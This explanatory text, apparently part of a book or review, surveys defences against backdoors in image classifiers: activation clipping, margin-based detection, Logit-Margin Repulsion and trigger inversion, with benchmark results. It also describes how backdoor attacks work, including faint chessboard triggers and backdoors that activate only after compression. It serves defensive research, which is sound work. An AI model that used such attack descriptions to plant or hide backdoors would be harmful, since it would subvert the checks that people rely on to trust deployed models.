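If a backdoor works because the network responds too strongly to the trigger, a defender could disable it without knowing what the trigger looks like, by limiting how strongly the network can respond to anything. Several post-training defences from the MM-BD group use this idea, and their results also help test whether the large margin plays any part in how a backdoor works.

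### How activation clipping works

Most image classifiers use ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Their output has no upper limit, so a trigger can send a very large signal through the network. Activation clipping adds a limit $z$ to a neuron's output after training, so a neuron that used to output $h$ now outputs $\min(h, z)$. The network's weights don't change.

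Suppose that one neuron feeds the "speed limit" logit with a weight of 1.5. On clean images, the neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, so it adds at most 3 to the logit. On a stop sign with the yellow square, its output is 10, so it adds 15. Limiting the output to 2 means the neuron adds at most 3 on any image, and it doesn't change the logit on clean images. In a convolutional layer, the same filter scans every part of the image, so all the outputs of one filter share a limit.

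Choosing the limits is the hard part, because the defender has no triggered images and can't see which neurons the trigger drives too high. They have to set a limit for every neuron using a small set of clean images. The backdoor still works if the limits are too high, but setting them too low cuts off ordinary features.

### Finding the lowest harmless limits

Wang and colleagues published a clipping method, MM-BM (maximum-margin backdoor mitigation), together with their detector. It looks for the lowest limits at which the network still classifies at least 95% of the clean set $D$ correctly. Let $Z$ stand for all the limits together, $z_l$ for those in layer $l$, and $\bar{g}_c(x; Z)$ for the logits of the clipped network. MM-BM minimises

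$$\frac{1}{|D|K}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{c}\left[\bar{g}_c(x; Z) - g_c(x)\right]^2 + \lambda \sum_l \|z_l\|.$$

The squared differences keep the clipped network's logits on clean images close to the original ones. Wang and colleagues match logits, not just labels, because fitting the labels would push the correct logits up further and overfit the small clean set. The other term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes high limits.

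1. Start with limits so high that they clip nothing.
2. Adjust the limits by gradient descent to reduce the objective.
3. Check the accuracy on the clean set. If it is at least 95%, increase $\lambda$ to push the limits lower. If not, reduce $\lambda$.
4. Repeat, and keep the lowest limits that passed the accuracy check.

Despite its name, MM-BM does not use margins. It limits the activations that supposedly produce them.

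On CIFAR-10, with 20 clean images per class, MM-BM reduced the attack success rate of patch, single-pixel and blended triggers from more than 91% to between 2% and 12%. It also worked on "all-to-all" attacks, in which every class is the target for some other class, reducing the average attack success rate to 1.7%. MM-BD has difficulty with these attacks because they leave no untouched classes for comparison, but MM-BM's clipping doesn't depend on singling out a class.

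*UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method. It chooses the limits by minimising the cross-entropy loss on clean images plus a penalty on the sum of the limits. The defender sets the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, and the penalty doubles while the drop is within that limit and halves when it exceeds it. Cheng and colleagues also tried the simpler rule of capping every neuron at the same percentile of its clean outputs, such as the 98th, but this was not enough against more advanced attacks, because some neurons serve the backdoor almost exclusively and others not at all.

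Clipping, which limits a neuron's output, can succeed where pruning, which removes whole neurons, fails, because some attacks train the network to use the same neurons for ordinary features and the trigger. For example, a neuron might output up to 2 for birds and 10 for the trigger. Pruning it would remove its response to the trigger but also damage the network's recognition of birds. Limiting its output to 2 blocks most of the response to the trigger without changing the response to birds.

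To check that triggers raise activations, Cheng and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks backdoored by 11 different attacks with a clean network. In each network, they picked the 1% of neurons in one layer that mattered most for triggered images. In the backdoored networks, these neurons had much higher outputs on triggered images than on clean ones. In the clean network, adding a patch made no visible difference to their outputs. But they selected the neurons for their importance to triggered images, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of a trigger's effect passes through other neurons.

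### Triggers that barely raise activations

MM-BM fails against the chessboard trigger. The attack success rate stayed above 99% with 20 clean images per class and was still 53% to 55% with 500.

For example, suppose a patch raises the outputs of five neurons from 2 to 10, and each neuron feeds the target logit with a weight of 1. The patch adds $5 \times 8 = 40$ to the logit. If clean images never drive these neurons above 2, capping them at 2 removes the whole effect. Now suppose a chessboard raises 400 neurons, also with a weight of 1, from 1 to 1.1 each. This adds 40 to the logit too, but capping the neurons at 2 changes nothing because they all stay within their normal range.

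Wang and colleagues found evidence for this explanation by running the search for limits twice on each of two backdoored networks, first with clean images and then with triggered images labelled as the target class. The second run identified the activations that the backdoor needs. For a patch trigger, some neurons needed much higher limits in the second run than in the first. For the chessboard trigger, the two sets of limits were far closer together, so limits low enough to block the trigger would also have blocked ordinary features.

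This failure is hard to explain if a backdoor consists of abnormally large activations, because the maximum margin of the chessboard trigger's target class is usually still an outlier.

### Penalising the maximum margin directly

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, therefore replaced the penalty on the limits with a penalty on the margins. Their method, MMAC (maximum-margin activation clipping), still works by clipping neurons, but it lowers a limit only as far as this helps to reduce extreme margins. Let $\bar{m}_c(x; Z)$ be the margin of class $c$ in the clipped network. For each class, the method finds $J$ inputs $x_{1c}, \dots, x_{Jc}$ at which this margin has a local maximum. The margin penalty is their average over all classes:

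$$P(Z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \bar{m}_c(x_{jc}; Z)$$

MMAC minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D|K}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{c}\left[\bar{g}_c(x; Z) - g_c(x)\right]^2 + \lambda P(Z).$$

The squared differences have the same role as in MM-BM. They also rule out the trivial solution of shrinking every logit, which would reduce all the margins without removing the backdoor.

The inputs with the largest margins change whenever the limits change, so the search alternates between two steps:

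1. Hold the limits fixed and start from random images. Use gradient ascent, as in MM-BD, to find inputs with large margins for each class.
2. Hold these inputs fixed and use gradient descent on the limits to reduce the objective.

On CIFAR-10, $J$ was 50. Using many local maxima matters because a large margin anywhere in the input space could come from a trigger, even if it is not the largest. The method treats all classes alike, so the defender does not need to know whether there is a backdoor or which class it targets.

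Wang, Miller and Kesidis connect clipping to their argument that a small trigger needs a steep response. A clipped neuron's output is flat above its limit, which reduces the slope that the trigger relies on. Their analysis shows that this reduction may be enough to disable the trigger, but doesn't prove that it will be.

MMAC is slower than MM-BM because it keeps searching for new inputs. Wang and colleagues measured 274 seconds per CIFAR-10 network for MMAC and 25 for MM-BM. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) lists MMAC and UNIT among the defences that need computationally heavy optimisation at deployment. Still, MMAC took only about a sixth of the time needed to train the network in Wang, Miller and Kesidis's experiments.

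### Results on CIFAR-10

The two clipping methods and four other ways of removing backdoors were tested against the same six attacks. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a patch-like trigger and retrains the network to ignore it. I-BAU finds small perturbations that cause errors and trains the network to resist them. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activations. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that clean images barely activate. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent and the range of clean accuracy across the six attacks. The last row shows MMDF, an extension of MMAC.

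| Method | Clean images per class | Chessboard | Patch | Blended patch | Warped | Input-dependent | Clean-label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 95.1 | 96.3 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 88.7–91.6 |
| Neural Cleanse | 500 | 63.7 | 28.1 | 71.0 | 99.6 | 86.1 | 20.7 | 68.4–88.5 |
| NAD | 200 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 79.9–87.1 |
| Fine-Pruning | 500 | 55.5 | 86.5 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 13.8 | 84.6–92.8 |
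| I-BAU | 100 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 35.6 | 86.7–89.7 |
| MM-BM | 50 | 81.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 86.1–89.1 |
| MMAC | 50 | 26.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 86.2–89.0 |
| MMDF | 50 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 86.8–90.0 |

MM-BM lowers the success rate of every attack except the chessboard to below 10%, using fewer clean images than any of the four rival methods. MMAC does no better than MM-BM on the patch, blended, input-dependent and clean-label attacks, so limiting activations is enough against those triggers without the margin penalty.

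MMAC helps most against the chessboard trigger, lowering the attack success rate from 81.8% to 26.2%. This is the best evidence from these experiments that the large margin and the backdoor share a mechanism, because the search does not use the trigger, yet suppressing the inputs with the most extreme margins also weakens the backdoor. However, the standard deviation across networks was 36 percentage points, so MMAC must have nearly disabled the backdoor in some networks and largely failed in others. I-BAU did much better against the chessboard, lowering the rate to 3.2%, probably because it assumes small additive perturbations like this one. After I-BAU, the networks classified 84.6% of chessboard images correctly, compared with 52.1% after MMAC.

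With five clean images per class, MMAC reduced the success rate of patch triggers to below 4%, but the chessboard trigger still succeeded 26.6% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 19.1% on GTSRB. When the CIFAR-10 attack used only one source class, the chessboard trigger still succeeded 58.0% of the time.

Clipping also works on neurons that can output large negative values, as long as the defender adds lower limits. With such neurons, MMAC reduced the success rate of a patch attack from 99.98% to 4.8%. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) also sets lower and upper limits, in networks whose neurons communicate by pulses. It describes the same trade-off, that a narrower range blocks more of the backdoor but also more of the signals needed to classify clean inputs.

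### Comparing the clipped and original networks

MMDF (maximum-margin defence framework) keeps both the original network and the one that MMAC has clipped, and runs every incoming image through both. If $c^*$ is the class that the original network predicts, MMDF calculates how much of that class's margin the clipping removes:

$$S(x) = m_{c^*}(x) - \bar{m}_{c^*}(x; Z)$$

Clipping should change the margin of a clean image very little and that of a triggered image a lot. MMDF fits a normal distribution to $S$ on the clean set and flags an input if its p-value is below 0.005, meaning $S$ is more than about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean.

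MMDF can catch a trigger that survives clipping. Suppose the original network classifies a triggered stop sign as "speed limit" with a margin of 12, and the clipped network makes the same prediction with a margin of 4. Then $S$ is 8. If clean images have an average $S$ of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, this value is 7.5 standard deviations above the average, so MMDF flags the image.

The defender keeps the original network's prediction for an unflagged image. For a flagged image, the defender can either refuse to answer or use the clipped network's prediction, excluding $c^*$. The results in the table come from the second option. The highest attack success rate is 3.4%, and the rate for the chessboard trigger falls to 0.5%.

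The exclusion rule explains much of this. If a trigger has fooled the original network, $c^*$ is the target class, and MMDF cannot return that class once it flags the image. The attack success rate is therefore roughly the share of triggered images that MMDF fails to flag, and is a poor measure of whether the clipped network has lost its backdoor. With the chessboard, MMDF classified only 67.4% of triggered images correctly and assigned nearly a third to wrong classes other than the target. The best result in this line of work thus depends on detecting triggered inputs while the classifier is in use, not only on repairing the network.

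Flagging also lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 91.4% to 89.0% when MMDF was applied to networks without a backdoor. Only flagged images can change class, so MMDF must have flagged at least 2.4% of clean images, about five times the nominal rate of 0.5%. Wang and colleagues warn that a small clean set gives an inaccurate null distribution. MMDF was less reliable outside the main CIFAR-10 experiments, and the chessboard attack on GTSRB still succeeded 18.0% of the time.

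### Does limiting margins also cure ordinary overfitting?

If a backdoor is a malicious form of ordinary overfitting, as Wang, Miller and Kesidis hold, limiting margins might also help with class imbalance and excessive training. They tested this with a third method, MMOM (maximum-margin overfitting mitigation), which minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D} -\log \bar{p}_y(x; Z) + \lambda P(Z),$$

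where $\bar{p}_y$ is the clipped network's probability for the correct label. The margin penalty $P(Z)$ is the same as in MMAC. The cross-entropy loss replaces the squared differences because a network trained on imbalanced data already has biased logits on clean images, and preserving them would preserve the bias.

The main test used the CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier that was trained on imbalanced data. The most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest, and each class had about 60% as many as the next larger one. The clean set had 50 images per class.

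| How the limits were chosen | Accuracy on balanced test images |
|---|---|
| No clipping | 73.4% |
| Preserving clean logits, with the margin penalty (MMAC) | 72.6% |
| Cross-entropy alone, without the margin penalty | 80.1% |
| Cross-entropy with the margin penalty (MMOM) | 81.0% |

MMOM improved accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, but cross-entropy alone accounts for 6.7 of them. The margin penalty shifted some accuracy from the most common class to the rarest. Increasing its weight to $10^{-3}$ reduced overall accuracy to 72.5%, worse than with no clipping. MMAC, the objective that removes backdoors, contains the same penalty but did not help.

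Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from adjusting the network on 500 balanced, labelled images. Wang, Miller and Kesidis did not compare MMOM with simpler ways of using those images, such as retraining the last layer. A large margin may accompany both backdoors and class imbalance, but reducing it is not the main reason the rare classes improve.

Results on other imbalanced datasets were mixed. When classes came in only two sizes, with a ratio of 100 between them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 67.9% to 77.4%. On CIFAR-100, the gains were at most 1.4 points, and in one case accuracy fell by 2.1 points. There the rare classes had only five training images each, and clipping cannot supply features that the network never learned. A method that corrects for class sizes during training reached 82.5% in the main CIFAR-10 test, and adding MMOM to it did not help.

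In the experiment on excessive training, extending training on the imbalanced data from 200 to 1,000 epochs raised overall test accuracy from 73.4% to 75.1%, although accuracy fell for the two rarest classes. Despite the experiment's name, the longer training had therefore not made overfitting worse overall in the textbook sense. MMOM then raised overall accuracy to 82.8%.

### Logit-Margin Repulsion

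*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes widening the gap between the correct class and the suspected target class on clean images, which looks like the opposite of reducing margins. Unlike clipping, the method changes the network's weights, and it requires knowing which class to suspect.

To find the target class, the method trains the network to misclassify a small batch of clean images until its accuracy is close to chance. This weakens the features used for ordinary classification but leaves the backdoor mostly intact, so the damaged network tends to predict the target class. The method then averages each class's log-probability over the batch and selects the class with the highest average, written $\hat{t}$.

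It then trains on clean images with three losses. For an image $x$ with the label $y$, they are:

$$L_{\text{SCE}} = \begin{cases} -\log p_y(x) & \text{if } y \neq \hat{t} \\ 0 & \text{if } y = \hat{t} \end{cases}$$

$$L_{\text{DSC}} = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; m_{\hat{t}}(x) + 3) & \text{if } y \neq \hat{t} \\ 0 & \text{if } y = \hat{t} \end{cases}$$

$$L_{\text{CM}} = \max(0,\; 0.5 - m_y(x))$$

The total loss is $L_{\text{SCE}} + L_{\text{DSC}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{CM}}$. Selective cross-entropy, $L_{\text{SCE}}$, is the usual loss but skips images of the suspected class, so that training does not strengthen that class. Directed suppression, $L_{\text{DSC}}$, penalizes the suspected class when it trails the leading class by less than 3 on images from other classes. If a clean stop sign has a logit of 4 for "stop" and 2 for the suspected class "speed limit", the margin of "speed limit" is −2 and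 the loss is 1. The loss is zero once the gap reaches 3. The conditional margin loss, $L_{\text{CM}}$, applies only when an image is misclassified or its correct class leads by less than 0.5, and keeps the other class boundaries stable.

This training may ruin the network's accuracy on genuine images of the suspected class, so a second phase repairs it. The method compares the last layer's weights for that class before and after the training. It deletes the features whose weights changed most, because those features probably linked the trigger to the target class. It then fine-tunes the network with the ordinary loss on all the clean images.

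Yang and colleagues tested nine conventional attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1% clean data. The defence reduced the average attack success rate from 96.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.0%. The best of the six other general-purpose defences left an average attack success rate of 3.4% and a clean accuracy of 93.2%. On photographs from 12 ImageNet classes, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 94.2% to 0.7%. None of the other defences in these tests used clipping.

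On a vision transformer, which does not rely on convolutions, the attack success rate of a blended trigger fell from 100% to 0.9%. However, the network classified only 67.6% of triggered images correctly, compared with 94.0% of clean ones.

According to the supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, the class-finding step identified the target class correctly in every trial, across 11 attacks and five combinations of network and dataset. But all of these networks had backdoors. The step always outputs a class, so its output doesn't show whether a network has a backdoor. A defender who applied it to a clean network would suppress a class that no attacker had targeted.

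### Backdoors that wake after compression

Some attackers hide a backdoor until the victim compresses the network to make it smaller or faster. Compression can mean quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer digits, or pruning, which here removes the filters with the smallest weights. The attacker trains the full network to classify triggered images correctly and its compressed version to assign them to the target class. A defender who tests the full network would find nothing wrong, even with the actual trigger.

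In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, removing half of the full network's filters raised the attack success rate from 0.4% to 99.99%. They applied each defence to the full network, compressed the result, and measured the attack success rate.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack success after compression, no defence | Attack success after compression, Logit-Margin Repulsion | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, Logit-Margin Repulsion |
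|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 99.7% | 0.5% | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| Quantisation, trained with a clean teacher network | 99.6% | 0.1% | 93.7% | 91.9% |
| Pruning | 99.99% | 1.5% | 81.7% | 84.1% |

Two defences built for quantisation also cut the success rate of those attacks to below 2%, but they left the pruning attack's above 99% and did little against most conventional backdoors. The strongest competing general-purpose defence had an average attack success rate of 2.1% over the three attacks, and its clean accuracy was about four points lower than that of Logit-Margin Repulsion.

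The pruning attack remained the hardest to defend against. In a VGG-16 network, its success rate after treatment was 5.0% when the user pruned half of the filters and 12.9% when they pruned 60%. Treatment also reduced the clean accuracy of the three uncompressed networks by four to seven percentage points, a considerable loss for someone who never compresses the model.

### Why widening and capping do not conflict

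MMAC and Logit-Margin Repulsion both remove backdoors, although MMAC reduces margins and Logit-Margin Repulsion widens them. Both methods lower the target class's margin, but at different inputs. If the target class is "speed limit", its margin on a clean stop sign is negative, and Logit-Margin Repulsion makes it more negative by widening the gap between "stop sign" and "speed limit". At the extreme inputs that MMAC finds, the margin of "speed limit" is large and positive, and MMAC reduces it.

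The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion* offers a derivation that connects the two. Let $x'$ be the image $x$ with the trigger added, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the trigger's push, the amount by which it raises the target class's margin:

$$m_t(x') = m_t(x) + \Delta(x)$$

The attack fails if the result is negative. A defender can therefore make the clean margin $m_t(x)$ more negative or make the push smaller. To bound the push, let $v$ be the change that the trigger causes in the features entering the last layer. Let $w_t$ be the last layer's weights for the target class, and $w_b$ those for the leading other class on the clean image. Then

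$$\Delta(x) \leq (w_t - w_b)^\top v \leq \|w_t - w_b\|\,\|v\|.$$

If the target class trails by more than this bound on every clean image of the other classes, the trigger cannot succeed. But the defender doesn't know $v$, so they cannot calculate the bound. Yang and colleagues chose the required gap of 3 because it worked in experiments.

Their measurements suggest that the wider gap is not the main reason the method works. On typical clean images, the target class already trailed by about 6 to 8 before treatment, so a required gap of 3 affects only the images near the boundary. The trigger's push toward the target class changed most. Before treatment, the trigger shifted the features almost exactly in the direction that favours that class. During training, the shift became smaller and less aligned with that direction, and the push fell to nearly zero.

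An experiment with different combinations of the losses supports this. On a ResNet-18 with a patch trigger, the attack success rate was 92.7% with cross-entropy alone. Selective cross-entropy with directed suppression lowered it to 69.6% at a required gap of 1 and to 4.8% at a gap of 10. Selective cross-entropy with only the conditional margin loss, which does not single out the suspected class, lowered it to 9.8%. On a vision transformer, however, the rate with only the conditional margin loss added was 64.9%, so directed suppression mattered more there.

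The size of the clean margin matters only relative to how much the trigger shifts it, since rescaling all the logits changes both by the same factor. If the clean margin is −7 and the trigger adds 12, the triggered image has a margin of +5 and the attack succeeds. Clipping might reduce the shift to 5, which gives the triggered image a margin of −2 and leaves the clean margin unchanged. Retraining might reduce the shift to 1, which gives a margin of −6.

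Yang and colleagues did not measure maximum margins, so it is unclear from their results whether removing the backdoor also removes the outlier that MM-BD tests for. A cap can lower maximum margins without harming ordinary predictions as long as it stays well above the margins needed to classify real photographs. For example, a class can lead by 7 on its own clean images while its maximum margin over all inputs falls from 40 to 15. A much tighter cap would start to harm ordinary predictions, which may be why MMOM's accuracy fell sharply when its margin penalty became too strong.

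## Defending by finding the trigger

In trigger inversion, the defender searches for a pattern that makes the network assign many clean images to the same class, hoping to reconstruct the attacker's trigger. Limiting margins, by contrast, can disable a backdoor without revealing anything about the trigger.

A reconstructed trigger is more useful than a warning based only on an outlying margin, because it is evidence that a person can look at, such as a yellow square that makes the network classify every stop sign as a speed limit sign. The search also identifies the target class. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) point out that someone with no replacement model might then still trust decisions for classes that the attack doesn't involve. The defender can also train the network to ignore the trigger by adding it to clean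 images and keeping their correct labels.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), measured how much the trigger helps this retraining. They took four networks poisoned with a white square as the trigger and two face recognition networks with a "Trojan" backdoor, whose trigger the attacker designs to excite chosen neurons. They retrained each network for one pass over a small set of clean images, usually a tenth of the training data. One version added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of the images, another added the real trigger to a fifth, and the third added no trigger. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

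| Network | Before retraining | Clean images only | With reconstructed trigger | With real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.9 | 93.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.4 | 95.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.2 | 95.1 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.0 | 93.3 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Faces, Trojan square | 99.9 | 10.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Faces, Trojan watermark | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

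On the four poisoned networks, retraining on clean images alone barely weakened the backdoors, while retraining with the reconstructed trigger worked nearly as well as using the real one. Retraining with the reconstructed trigger lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points, on traffic signs. Ordinary retraining removed most of the effect of the Trojan backdoors.

### How Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger

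For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that sends any image to that class, then checks whether one class has an unusually small patch. If a backdoor is triggered by a patch of 16 pixels, the smallest patch for its target class covers at most 16 pixels. For a class without a backdoor, the patch should have to cover much more of the image.

It uses the patch formula from the background section, with a mask $m$ and a pattern $u$, but lets the mask take any value between 0 and 1. For a suspected target class $t$ and a set $D$ of clean images, it minimises

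$$\sum_{x \in D} -\log p_t\big((1-m)\odot x + m \odot u\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1,$$

where $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values over all pixels. The first term falls as more images move to class $t$. Without the second term, the search could simply paste a whole photograph of a speed limit sign over every image. On a 32-by-32 image, that mask would have a size of 1,024, whereas a 4-by-4 sticker has a size of 16. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch still moves at least 99% of the images.

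The outlier test uses medians, which a single extreme value barely affects. Suppose five classes need masks of size 12, 60, 66, 70 and 80. The median is 66, and the distances from it are 54, 6, 0, 4 and 14. The median of these distances is 6. The test multiplies this by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 8.9. The class with the mask of size 12 has an anomaly index of 54/8.9, or about 6.1. Neural Cleanse flags any class with an index above 2 whose mask is smaller than the median, so it flags only this class.

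All six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all had an index below 2. The search found the white squares in the right place. In the digit network, the real trigger covered 16 pixels and the reconstructed mask had a size of 12. In the Trojan square network, however, the real trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstructed one had a size of 311 and appeared elsewhere in the image.

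Both patterns set off the backdoor, as one would expect if a backdoor is an internal region that many patterns can reach, which is how *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* describes it. But a repair based on a substitute trigger can leave the attacker's trigger working. When Wang, Yao and colleagues used the reconstructed Trojan trigger to choose which neurons to prune, and pruned 30%, the reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, while the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

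The outlier test also depends on the trigger being small and most classes having no backdoor. On traffic signs, a white square larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, no longer stood out. The test also became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, although the search still reconstructed every trigger. Retraining on the reconstructed triggers for all classes reduced the average attack success rate to 2.8% even when every class had a backdoor.

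### Searching for faint patterns and ordinary objects

Mask size is a poor measure of a faint pattern that covers the whole image. On a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, the chessboard trigger changes 512 pixels by 3/255, while a 4-by-4 patch might turn 16 pixels from black to white. The chessboard's mask is 32 times as large, but the length of its change (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) is only about 0.27, compared with 4 for the patch.

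The detector PT-RED, from *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), therefore searches for additive patterns and measures their strength. For each source class $s$ and target class $t$, it looks for the smallest perturbation $v_{st}$ that moves a chosen share of the source images to the target class. It then tests whether the largest value of

$$r_{st} = \frac{1}{\|v_{st}\|}$$

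is an outlier. Going through pairs of classes allows it to find a backdoor that works on only one source class, but a ten-class network has 90 such pairs.

Some pairs need only a small perturbation because the network already confuses the two classes. PT-RED corrects for this by fitting a curve to the perturbation sizes and misclassification rates from its search. Suppose the network already classifies 10% of cats as dogs, and a perturbation of length 0.8 raises this to the required share. If going from 0% to 10% would take a length of 0.3 according to the curve, the corrected length is 1.1, and $r_{st}$ falls from 1.25 to 0.91.

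Miller and colleagues tested the detector on 25 attacked and 25 clean CIFAR-10 networks and found that it did much better than an earlier detector. But a pattern that reveals the attack can be a poor copy of the trigger. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020), a search of this kind recovered only a patch of the chessboard trigger. For five of six attacks, subtracting the estimated pattern from the training images did not reliably identify the poisoned ones.

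A visible trigger can also be an ordinary object, such as a tennis ball beside a chihuahua in a photograph that the attacker labels as an Abyssinian cat. Xiang and colleagues found that if such an object is always in the same place during training, moving it by one row or column of pixels at test time severely weakens the attack. An attacker who wants a robust trigger therefore has to vary its position during training. The network then responds to the trigger anywhere in the image, so the defender doesn't have to find the right location. Their detector fixes the size of a region and measures what share of the images from a source class a pattern inside that region can move to a target class. For a backdoored pair of classes, a small region should be enough to move most of the images.

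### Searching in the network's features

Warped triggers and changes of image style have no fixed pattern of pixels to reconstruct. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, showed that searches for a static pattern fail on style triggers. Their method, FeatureRE, searches the network's internal features instead. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, argue that such methods still depend on guessing the form of a backdoor the defender knows nothing about. Their alternative, BTI-DBF, starts with clean images, which the defender does have.

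Let $a(x)$ be the features that the convolutional layers compute and $L(\cdot, y)$ the loss after the remaining layers. BTI-DBF first looks for a mask $q$ over the features, with values between 0 and 1, that minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \big[L(a(x) \odot q,\, y) - L(a(x) \odot (1-q),\, y)\big].$$

The features that $q$ selects should be enough to classify clean images, and the rest should be useless for that purpose. The second step trains a generator $G$, a network that turns a clean image into a triggered one, by minimising

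$$\sum_{x \in D} \big[\|(a(x) - a(G(x))) \odot q\| - \|(a(x) - a(G(x))) \odot (1-q)\|\big],$$

with a limit on how far $G(x)$ may differ from $x$. The generator thus leaves the ordinary features alone and changes the others as much as it can. Since neither step mentions a target class, BTI-DBF does not have to try each class in turn.

Xu and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 networks with different target classes for each attack and ran every method five times on each. The table shows the percentage of images with reconstructed triggers that led to the right target class.

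| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended | 100 | 92 | 96 | 100 |
| Clean-label | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Warped | 16 | 18 | 86 | 100 |
| Input-dependent | 18 | 22 | 18 | 100 |
| Reduced colours | 16 | 16 | 34 | 98 |

A random guess would be right 10% of the time, so Neural Cleanse was little better than guessing on the last three attacks. BTI-DBF took about 60 seconds per network, less than a twentieth of the time UNICORN needed. Every network in this test had a backdoor, so the results don't show how BTI-DBF would behave on a clean network, where its generator would still produce some pattern.

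The method also removes backdoors by retraining the network on the generator's images with correct labels. This cut the attack success rate to below 10% for every attack on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 100-class part of ImageNet, while clean accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the blended trigger still succeeded 31.8% of the time after a single reconstruction, and the rate fell to 7.9% only when the defender alternated between reconstructing the trigger and retraining.

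Later work found weaknesses in both steps. *BAN* (2024) points out that nothing keeps the mask small. Keeping all features gives a low loss and removing all of them gives a high one, so a mask of all ones can score well without separating anything. *BAN* replaces the first step with a constrained version. *REFINE* (2025) found that BTI-DBF reproduced a patch trigger well on CIFAR-10, but that its pattern for a blended trigger differed greatly from the real one. A wrong pattern can still lead to the right class, so this is consistent with Xu and colleagues' 100% for blended triggers. But if a defender uses the wrong pattern to build a filter for incoming images, the filter may damage ordinary features and leave the trigger in place. *REFINE* therefore argues for defences that don't use inversion.

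### Reconstructing the trigger's effect instead of the trigger

A defender who only wants to repair the network may not need the trigger itself. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (November 2025), Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues proposed reconstructing only the change that a trigger causes in the features entering the last layer. They assume that this change is small and roughly the same for every image.

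Let $a(x)$ now stand for those last-layer inputs, and let $w_k$ be the last layer's weights for class $k$. For each class, the method finds the shortest shift $s_k$ that moves every clean image into that class:

$$\min_{s_k} \tfrac{1}{2}\|s_k\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top (a(x_i) + s_k) \geq 0 \ \text{ for every image } i \text{ and class } j \neq k.$$

The left side of each constraint is the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ after the shift, ignoring the last layer's biases. The constraints therefore require class $k$ to have a margin of at least zero on every image. For each rival class, only the image on which class $k$ trails furthest matters, so a ten-class network has nine constraints. Unlike in a search over pixels, every local solution to this problem is also a global one.

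With only two classes, the length of the shortest shift is the largest deficit divided by $\|w_k - w_j\|$. If class $k$'s largest deficit is 6, the shift has length 3 when the weight difference has length 2, and length 1.2 when the weight difference has length 5. Doubling all the last layer's weights doubles both the deficit and the length of the weight difference, which leaves the shift unchanged, so this measure avoids the scale problem of raw margins.

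The method then converts the 10, 43 or 200 lengths to standard scores, which are the number of standard deviations from the mean. It flags a class if its shift is unusually short. The table shows the lowest scores.

| Dataset | Clean network | Target class under six attacks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −2.0 |
| GTSRB | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −2.0 |
| TinyImageNet | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −3.5 |

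The target class stood out every time, but one clean network per dataset gives little evidence about false alarms, and a threshold of −2.0 would have flagged the clean TinyImageNet network. Part of the difference between datasets arises because the lowest possible standard score of this kind depends on the number of values. It is −3 for ten values and about −14 for 200.

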